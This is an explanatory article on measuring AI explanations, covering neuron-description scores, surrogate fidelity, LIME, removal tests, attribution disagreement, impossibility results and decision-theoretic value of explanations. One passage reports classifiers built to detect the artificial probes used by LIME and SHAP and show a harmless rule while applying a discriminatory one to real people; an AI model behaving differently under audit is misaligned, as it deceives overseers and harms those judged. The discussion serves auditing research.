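Suppose the description is "words about missed payments" and the text is "She defaulted in March". The simulator should predict a high activation at "defaulted" and low ones elsewhere. If the real neuron is also highly active at "March", the prediction is wrong and the description gets a lower score.

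The vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's behavior when the neuron was most active. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. People's descriptions scored better than GPT-4's but still poorly, according to ITC.ua's *GPT-4 вивчає логіку GPT-2 у дослідженні OpenAI*, a Ukrainian news report from the time.

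A neuron may score low because it responds to unrelated things (*polysemanticity*) or to one thing for which people have no word. GPT-4 may also have missed a simple pattern, or the simulator may have misapplied a good description. OpenAI asked for short descriptions, so a neuron with complicated but orderly behaviour could also score badly. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its first attempt, so some of the failures must have come from the tools rather than the neurons.

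High scores also need careful interpretation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) devised two stricter tests for descriptions of this kind. A description passes the first if the neuron is active for all texts that refer to the concept and for no others. The description "missed payments" would fail if the neuron were also active for missed trains. The second tests the causal claim that the concept influences the model's behaviour through that neuron. A description could predict activations well and still fail this test if nothing later in the network depended on the neuron.

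### From 1.7% to 70%

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 project at OpenAI and is now at the AI company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on October 15, 2026. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for polysemanticity. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata managed to interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

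| Analysis | What the researchers examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All neurons in GPT-2 XL | A description that scores at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
| The 2023 figure in press reports | All neurons in GPT-2 XL | A less demanding standard than 0.8 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | "Neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

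The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, which quotes the essay at length. The 1.7% amounts to about 5,200 neurons, around five times as many as had a description scoring 0.8, so it must be based on a lower threshold. The 90% comes from a different and much newer model. It also counts *poles*, the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one meaning in each direction would count as two successes.

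The comparison within GPT-2 XL is fairer because the network is the same. Chance explains very little of the difference, since the margin of error for a random sample of 500 is about four percentage points. The remaining possible explanations are the tools and the criterion.

Cammarata's examples show that better tools and more careful looking help. One neuron in a recent language model was active for "pr" but also for some Bengali text and for web addresses in an encoded format. This looked like an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, and found "pr" there too. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers treated it for years as a standard example of polysemanticity, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes.

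Someone who knew only the new description could have predicted that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. They could not have predicted this from "cats and cars". A simulator test is meant to collect this kind of evidence. These results don't show that the neuron responds to every V shape, which Huang and colleagues' first test would require. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

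The change of criterion is probably just as important. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts such a chain as one meaning with offshoots. But a simulator given only the description "the letters iy" would have no basis for predicting activity at "do it yourself", so the description would lose points under the 2023 procedure. A neuron can therefore have one main meaning by the new criterion even if its description scores badly by the old one. For the neurons outside the 1.7%, the procedure had not found a description good enough to predict their activity, but they could still have a single meaning.

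Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring Cammarata's new descriptions of the 500 neurons with the 2023 procedure. If most scored well, better descriptions would explain most of the increase; if most still scored badly, the change in counting would.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the new criterion is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him and that he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture. Looking at examples is unlikely to settle the objection, because people can find a common theme in almost any group of things if the theme is general enough. Testing predictions about new inputs is a better check, since a theme that is too general will predict activity where there is none. Cammarata calls the essay a working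 hypothesis and the study of Qwen3-32B preliminary, with a technical paper to follow.

Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that even a correct description of a neuron may be incomplete, because the neuron could play a quite different part in combination with others. Lipton's distinction between understanding a model's parts and understanding the whole model raises the same difficulty. Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues that each neuron researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. A loan officer with a correct label for every neuron in a lender's network would still have to find out which combination of neurons had led to a particular refusal.

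## Fidelity: does the explanation match the model?

A loan officer can understand every word of an explanation and still be wrong about the model, because the explanation may describe a different calculation. Fidelity, the match between an explanation and the model, is easiest to measure for a surrogate, which produces outputs of its own. Researchers run the surrogate and the original model on the same cases and count how often they agree:

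fidelity = number of cases with the same output ÷ total number of cases

Fidelity is separate from accuracy about the world. If a lender's model approves a borrower who later defaults, a faithful surrogate approves that borrower too. A surrogate that refused the loan would misrepresent the model, even though refusing would have been the right decision.

A high overall figure can hide failures on the cases that matter most. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate compares with it as follows:

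| | Surrogate approves | Surrogate refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Model refuses | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 920 of the 1,000 files, so its fidelity is 92%. Among the 100 applicants the model refused, who are the most likely to want an explanation, fidelity is only 60%. The surrogate can't explain the other 40 refusals, because it would have approved those applicants. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal the problem, since the surrogate also refuses exactly 100 people. The 92% is much less impressive than it sounds, because a surrogate that approved everybody would score 90% without explaining a single refusal.

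Agreement can be lower than this in practice. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best technique agreed with the model on only about 85% of cases, and LIME often scored lower.

### What LIME minimises

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate to a model's behaviour near one case. For a case *x*, it looks for the surrogate *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

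L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the original model, L measures how badly the surrogate imitates it near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated the surrogate is. To calculate L, LIME adds up the surrogate's squared errors on the altered copies of the case, giving more weight to closer copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is the same copy described in terms a person can read, such as which words are present. D is the distance between the copy and the original case, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The same error therefore counts about 40 times as much on the closer copy.

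Without the penalty Ω, the best surrogate might be as hard to read as the model. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero if at most *K* inputs have nonzero weights and to infinity otherwise. A smaller *K* makes the explanation shorter but leaves out more of what the model does.

LIME requires someone to choose σ and *K*. With a large σ, the explanation partly describes applicants quite unlike this one, while a small σ limits it to very slight changes. LIME can therefore give two different explanations of one refusal, each the best available for its settings. There may also be no good linear surrogate if the model's behaviour changes sharply near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user.

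*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested it on models simple enough to show which words they used. The models classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls this kind of test a "white box check". It is good evidence about simple models, but people mostly need LIME for models where nobody knows which features determined the prediction. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that without correct attributions for comparison, fidelity scores usually give only a rough idea of which technique is better.

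### The same outputs for different reasons

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same information. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the US data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate could reproduce many of the outputs with a rule about race. A judge who saw the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model used race as an input.

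Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in the US justice system. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and claimed that COMPAS depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model is a poor account of how COMPAS works, though that would not make COMPAS fair.

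An explanation can correctly describe a rule that the model never applies to real people. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that hid their most important input from LIME and SHAP. Both techniques test a model on artificial copies of real inputs, so a classifier can apply a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to inputs that look artificial. The explanation then describes the harmless rule.

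Sullivan therefore distinguishes two tests. In the first, the explanation and the model must give the same output for every input. In the second, researchers remove the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model's output stays the same. Only the second tests whether the explanation gives the right reasons for the output, and Sullivan suggests that a good explanation may have to pass both.

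### Changing the inputs

Removal tests for feature attributions work in a similar way. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's confidence falls when researchers remove the inputs that an explanation calls important, so a larger fall is better. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when they keep only those inputs, so a smaller fall is better. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of refusal, and two explanations each name two inputs:

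| Inputs named | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and debt | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Missed payments and income | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

One explanation can score better on comprehensiveness while another scores better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing measures can rank the same pair of explanations differently, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the technique that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another, and recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

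It is also unclear what removing an input means. A loan file needs some value for income, so researchers might replace the real one with zero or an average. The training data may have contained no such file, and the model's output may change because the file is strange, not because income was important. Hooker and colleagues avoid this by retraining the model without the input, but the retrained model is a different model and may get the same information from other inputs. Retraining also isn't always possible. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often need explanations for models they have no access to.

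Related inputs also cause trouble for removal tests. If missed payments and a credit score contain much the same information, removing either one may barely change the model's output, making both look unimportant. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar effect with a technique that removes one word at a time. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because removing a single word often left a tree's output unchanged. *CID* (2025) adds that interactions and correlations between inputs can make a model's confidence rise and fall unevenly during a removal test.

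The test can also resemble the technique it evaluates. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared four techniques on databases, using a test that removed information in the same way as three of them. Those three produced similar rankings and fidelity scores, while the fourth scored quite differently. The scores may therefore partly reflect how closely each technique's method of removal matched the test's. Different inputs also sometimes produced similar scores, so a good score doesn't show that an explanation has found the only important ones.

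### Changing the model

Researchers can instead replace some of a network's learned parameters with random numbers. This damages the model, so a faithful explanation should change too. *Evaluating Explainability* tested two techniques that highlight important parts of an image this way. Comparing the explanations before and after the damage showed that the techniques did not both have high fidelity, although the model's accuracy alone would have suggested that they did. If an explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network had learned in the damaged layers. Changing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation could be wrong both before and after the damage.

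More precise tests change one internal part of the model. To check whether an internal feature carries information about missed payments, a researcher can run the network on two files that differ only in missed payments, then copy the feature's activation from one run into the other and see whether the output changes. If it does, the feature affects the output for that file. If it doesn't, the feature may still matter, because another part of the network could be doing the same job. The copied activation may also put the network into a state that no real file would produce.

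These tests come closest to checking how a model reaches its output, but they are hard to apply widely. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes MIB, a recent benchmark that compares techniques for locating internal mechanisms. Researchers previously had no common way to compare them. The paper also notes that many studies of language models examine only how the model predicts a single next word or word fragment. Most techniques need access to a model's parameters, which companies often keep private, so an applicant or an outside auditor usually can't run such a test.

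### Why people can't judge fidelity by reading

None of these tests relies on people's judgement of whether an explanation seems right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that such judgements measure plausibility, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. Comparing an explanation with reasons that people wrote beforehand has the same flaw. A model may be wrong, or right for a strange reason, and a faithful explanation should then look wrong or strange.

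An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons, may wrongly believe that those reasons produced the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

An explanation can also help users perform better without matching the model's reasoning, so usefulness and fidelity need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, because the highlights would indicate whether the model was likely to be right, even though they had nothing to do with its reasons.

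### When attribution techniques disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution techniques on one output and get different answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such techniques, and 21 said they had often seen the explanations disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers used these interviews to develop six measures of agreement. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of inputs that appear in both explanations' top *k*:

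feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-*k* lists ÷ *k*

If one technique ranks missed payments, debt and income highest, and another ranks debt, missed payments and age highest, their *feature agreement* is 2/3 because they share two of their top three inputs. *Rank agreement* counts only shared inputs in the same position, so here it is zero. *Sign agreement* counts shared inputs to which both techniques assign the same direction of effect on the output, and *signed rank agreement* also requires the same position. The other two measures compare how the techniques order any inputs the user chooses.

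Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation techniques to models of tables, text and images. On COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of techniques sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, partly because two random lists of five inputs out of seven would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, but two techniques that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

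Some of these techniques measure different things. A *gradient* measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes very slightly, while SHAP divides the difference between this output and an average one among the inputs. Both can be calculated correctly and still rank income differently, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. It is still a serious problem for a user who just wants to know the most important reason. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite technique, or didn't know how to settle them.

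### What an attribution can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions can be useless for predicting how a model responds to a change. Their result covers techniques with two properties. A technique is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline:

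sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

Suppose a model uses only income to predict the risk of default, and it gives an applicant a 30% risk when the average is 20%. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, so income must have a score of +10 points. That score would be the same whether a slightly higher income raised or lowered this applicant's risk, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning a little more would help.

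The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Consider any rule for deciding from an attribution whether the output rises or falls as income rises. Its specificity is its lowest chance of being right about any model whose output rises, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right about any model whose output falls. Then:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. The theorem requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can, and a baseline that includes values outside the range of changes in question. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most techniques identify correctly, or to LIME.

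This is a worst-case guarantee, so SHAP could still work well on typical models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on three sets of images and five tables of data, one of which held credit applications. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no technique did much better than guessing on the images.

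*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It suggests scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then testing the model directly. A lender can find out whether earning $5,000 more would reverse a refusal by changing the income in the file and running the model again. Broader questions take more runs. In one of their examples, finding out whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs, and this grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

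### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin goes further, arguing that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use the explanation instead. So if a model is too complicated to read, any readable explanation of it must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong for one person in ten, and users who can't tell which people it is wrong about have little reason to trust it for anybody.

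The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, at least for tables of meaningful data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information to predict new arrests, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts them equally well. Requiring more inputs also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

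One weakness of Rudin's main argument is that it treats an explanation as a complete replacement for the model, when a partial explanation can be entirely true without replacing anything. For example, a lender can check the claim "The model would have approved this loan if the debt had been 15% lower" by running the model. The lender can also find some of a surrogate's mistakes by comparing its output with the model's for each applicant, and withhold the surrogate's explanation when the two differ. That would catch the 40 unexplained refusals in the earlier example, but not the cases where the surrogate matches the model's output for the wrong reason.

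A partial explanation can also reveal a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" from the messages' headers. A developer could see from this that it would do badly on other texts, even without a complete account of how it worked.

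Jacovi and Goldberg agree that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, but they propose measuring degrees of fidelity for particular tasks or kinds of input. They also argue that readable models should be tested too. Researchers once regarded attention in language models as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether it shows a model's reasons.

Philosophers who compare explanations to idealised scientific models deny that an explanation is untrustworthy just because it is wrong somewhere. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximations can give people justified understanding within limits. Sullivan accepts that false assumptions can be helpful, but only if they distort things that make no difference to the result. The ideal gas model passes this test at low pressure, where the forces between molecules hardly matter. A Dutch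 model of nitrogen pollution failed it by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, which attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail the test too. An explanation that is probably right may be good enough for a developer looking for faults, but an applicant who has been refused may want the actual reason.

The remaining disagreement is about performance. For images, complex models are often more accurate but harder to describe correctly, a conflict between what Murdoch and colleagues call predictive and descriptive accuracy. Rudin acknowledges deep learning's large advantage with images but thinks developers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Nobody has a short list of rules that performs as well as a large language model. Loan applications are much more like the data on which readable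 models do well. A lender can measure any accuracy it would lose by using a readable model if it trains both kinds on its own records and compares their errors.

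## Calculating what an explanation is worth for a decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is useless to a doctor who would have made the same decision without it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026), Hullman, Guo and Ustun argue that explanations are valuable only if they improve results on a specific task. They use statistical decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty) to calculate how much people could gain from an explanation and how much they actually gain.

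Like δ-interpretability, this approach measures performance, but it also estimates the best score anyone could achieve. Researchers can then tell whether an explanation was poor or whether the task left little room for improvement.

### A biopsy decision

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. Hullman and colleagues describe such a decision in these terms:

- The *state* is the unknown fact that matters, here whether the patient has the disease.
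- The *action* is what the doctor chooses, here to do a biopsy or not.
- The *utility* is the score for each combination of action and state.
- The *signal* is whatever the doctor knows when deciding, such as the patient's record, a model's output and an explanation.

A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores ε in either case, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the benefit of avoiding an invasive procedure. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected score of *p*, so it is the better choice when *p* is greater than ε.

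Let ε be 0.5, and suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else would score 0.4 on average by doing a biopsy on everyone and 0.5 by doing none, so the best score without a signal is 0.5. Now suppose a signal splits the patients into two equal halves, with risks of 70% and 10%. The doctor should do biopsies only on the high-risk half, which gives an average score of

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

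The signal is therefore worth 0.1. In general, if u(a, s) is the utility of action *a* in state *s* and E is an average weighted by probability:

best score without a signal: R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

best score with signal V: R(V) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V]]

value of the signal = R(V) − R(∅)

R(V) is the score of an ideal agent who knows how often each signal accompanies each state and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody with only that signal can do better on average. An informative signal can still have no value for the decision. If the two halves had risks of 45% and 35%, the best action would still be to do no biopsies, and the score would stay at 0.5.

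Real doctors may do worse than the ideal agent. Suppose they see 100 patients, 50 from each half:

| | High-risk patients who get a biopsy | Low-risk patients who get a biopsy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without an explanation | 30 | 10 | 0.52 |
| Doctors with an explanation | 40 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Ideal agent | 50 | 0 | 0.60 |

The explanation raises the doctors' score by 0.04, which is its *behavioural value*.

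### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from most explanations

A SHAP or LIME explanation is the result of a calculation on the model's inputs and output. Hullman and colleagues prove that such an explanation has no value for an ideal agent who already has those inputs and that output:

R(inputs, output, explanation) = R(inputs, output)

An ideal agent could work out the explanation from the patient's record and the model's output, so reading the explanation can't change the agent's estimate of the risk. The proof relies on a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal without adding new information never raises the best achievable score. By the same reasoning, the ideal agent doesn't need the model's output either, because it is calculated from the patient's record.

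Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the best achievable score depends on the task, not the explanation technique, so a developer can't raise it by replacing SHAP with something better. This assumes that the user can see everything the model used. If a lender's model reads bank statements that the loan officer never sees, an explanation that mentions an overdraft could help even an ideal loan officer.

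People are not ideal agents, so an explanation can help them use information they already have. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines *usable* information relative to the methods of prediction available to a particular agent. Its example is an encrypted message. In standard information theory, the encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Under the paper's definition, decrypting the message creates usable information. An explanation might do the same for a doctor by picking out three relevant findings from a long record.

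Hullman and colleagues describe two ways a person might fall short when making a decision. A doctor may have only a rough idea of what a patient's record implies about the disease, and a feature attribution could clarify the connection. Another doctor may know the probabilities but not always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation could help this doctor judge when to rely on the model, for example by showing that it based its output on a finding the doctor knows to be irrelevant. Both doctors need some medical knowledge to benefit from the explanation. Someone without it would have no basis for judging the explanation and would need more direct information, such as the probability that the model is right.

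The proof means that a developer who expects an ordinary attribution to help has to say what users are failing to do with the information they already have. It doesn't show that explanations will help people, since a doctor can also misread one and make a worse decision than before.

### Three values and how to estimate them

Hullman and colleagues define two values besides the behavioural one. The *theoretical value* is the most anyone could gain from information about individual cases. The *human-complementary value* is how much of that information people's own decisions don't yet reflect.

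| Value | Calculation | What researchers need | In the biopsy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal agent's score with the inputs, minus its score without them | Cases with known true states | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | Ideal agent's score with the inputs, minus its score with only people's decisions | The same cases, with decisions people made without the explanation | 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 |
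| Behavioural | People's score with the explanation, minus their score without it | An experiment that assigns explanations at random | 0.56 − 0.52 = 0.04 |

The doctors in the example gained half of the 0.08 available to them. The 0.52 in the second row is the score of an ideal agent who sees only whether the doctors chose a biopsy. The patients they chose have a 55% risk and the others a 30% risk, so the agent would follow the doctors and get the same score as they did.

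A doctor who did biopsies on all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones would score only 0.3, but an ideal agent who saw those decisions would do the opposite and score 0.6. The human-complementary value would be zero because the doctor's decisions already separate the two groups perfectly. A low value therefore means that the doctor has little to gain from new information, but could still gain a lot by making better use of the information already available.

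Researchers can also calculate how much of each value an ideal agent could get from the explanation alone, without the inputs. Hullman and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. The X-rays had a human-complementary value of about 0.12, but the explanations (attributions and similar cases) provided little of that value on their own. The researchers used rules to infer the doctors' decisions from radiology reports, and nobody in the data was deciding whether to do a biopsy.

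In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework, Hullman recommends checking the theoretical value first, then the human-complementary value, and running an experiment only if both are high. This could save a lot of effort, because the first check needs no participants and the second needs only a sample of people's ordinary decisions.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it can add to an expert's decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that a model can improve by getting better at things the expert already knows, in which case the expert gains almost nothing. People may also fail to use what a model adds. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined earlier data on spotting deepfake videos. The AI's outputs contained about 65% of the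 available information value, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's outputs, their judgements still contained only about 30%.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether human-complementary value predicts which model will help people most. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with one of two models. Participants saw six facts about each house, two of them disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%, because the researchers had added noise to the first model's data.

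The six-fact model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the four-fact model by 5.96, a small difference in the expected direction. The choice of explanation mattered more. With the six-fact model, people improved by 5.96 points without an explanation, 5.88 with SHAP, and 6.94 when the SHAP display also highlighted the facts that gave the model information people lacked. With the four-fact model, people who saw the highlighted display improved by only 5.31 points. The researchers designed the task so that one model would have information people didn't, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

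### Hotel reviews and product reviews

Hullman and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with a model's help. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reported one of them, in which online workers were asked to spot fake hotel reviews. The dataset contained 800 reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 that paid volunteers had invented. The model classified 87% of the test reviews correctly, while people working alone got 51.1% right, hardly better than guessing.

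People's accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the model's output. It rose to 69.7% when they also saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, and to 72.5% when they instead saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model. In the reanalysis, the behavioural value was 0.10 for heatmaps and 0.08 for similar reviews, and both gains were statistically significant.

Hullman and colleagues estimate that people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for such gains. An ideal agent could have got 40–50% of that value from the heatmaps or the similar reviews alone.

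However, heatmaps that shaded words at random had a behavioural value of 0.07, more than two thirds of the gain from real ones. Random shading contains no information about whether a review is fake, but it made people follow the model more often. This improved their scores because the model was right much more often than they were. Lai and Tan found that people followed the model in 78.7% of cases with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones, so the content of the heatmap made some difference. But telling people that the model was about 87% accurate, without any explanation, raised their accuracy to 74.6%. Even falsely telling them that it was 50% accurate led to significantly better results than giving no accuracy figure. A high behavioural value can therefore come from greater trust in a good model, and the same explanation could do harm if the model were worse.

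The other reanalysis used an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation helped much. Behavioural values ranged from 0 to 0.01 for book reviews and from −0.02 to 0 for beer reviews. With one exception, the explanations contained almost no information about the correct answer that people's own decisions didn't already contain.

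Hullman and colleagues conclude that their framework would have predicted this disappointing result before the experiment. But they already knew the result when they did the calculation, and two experiments are a weak test. Their prediction is also based on the information in the explanations, but they say most of the potential gain in the hotel task came from helping people use the reviews better. Explanations might have done this for books and beers too.

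### An audit with a simulated auditor

Hullman and colleagues also applied the framework to internal features. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. In each test, an auditor saw a text and one model's continuation of it, then decided whether to flag the model as trained on toxic comments. The auditor might also see descriptions of up to five internal features. The researchers had found these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features.

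The theoretical calculation suggests that three features are enough, because an ideal agent could get about 96% of the available value from those features alone and almost nothing from adding more. The auditor did much worse, with a behavioural value of zero for one or two features, 0.02 for three and 0.04 for five. It still gained from extra features when an ideal agent would have gained almost nothing, which suggests that it was not getting all it could from the first three.

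The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model that the researchers used in place of people. It had also written the feature descriptions, so they may have been easier for it to use than for a person. The researchers asked it whether each model was "toxic/harmful" but scored it on whether the model's training data were toxic. A model trained on toxic comments can still produce a harmless continuation, so some of the auditor's "mistakes" may have been reasonable answers to the question.

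In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) criticised similar gaps in experiments with people. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of those 39 had given any group of participants enough information to identify the best decision, including how the researchers would score their answers. Participants who have to guess whether a missed disease counts for more than an unnecessary biopsy may make different choices without being irrational.

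### What the calculation requires

Someone has to choose the utilities, and the choice can greatly change the results. If ε in the biopsy example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the value of the signal rises from 0.1 to 0.15. If ε rises to 0.8, the signal is worth nothing, because even a 70% risk no longer justifies a biopsy. The example also scores missing a disease the same as sparing a healthy patient a biopsy, which few doctors would accept. If every correct decision scored 1 and every mistake 0, the signal would be worth 0.2.

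When the right utilities are unclear, Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every risk threshold at which a doctor might switch to a biopsy, and reporting the lowest value. For the biopsy signal, it is zero because the signal can't change the decision of a doctor who requires a risk above 70%. The method is more useful for comparing signals. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision that depends on whether the patient has the disease.

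Researchers also need to know the true state in a set of past cases. A lender can see whether approved borrowers repaid their loans but not whether refused applicants would have. For some questions, such as whether a refusal was fair, people may not agree that a true state exists.

Images and texts cause a further difficulty because hardly any two are identical. If every X-ray in the data is unique, an ideal agent could match each one to its recorded diagnosis and get a perfect score. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and treating each group as a single signal. They look for the grouping with the highest score among those whose score drops by less than 0.01 on held-out data.

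Even so, their estimates may be too high. The rounded figures for the hotel reviews imply that an ideal agent would be right nearly 100% of the time, far above the model's 87%. Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review word for word, and no reader could then identify the fake from the text alone.

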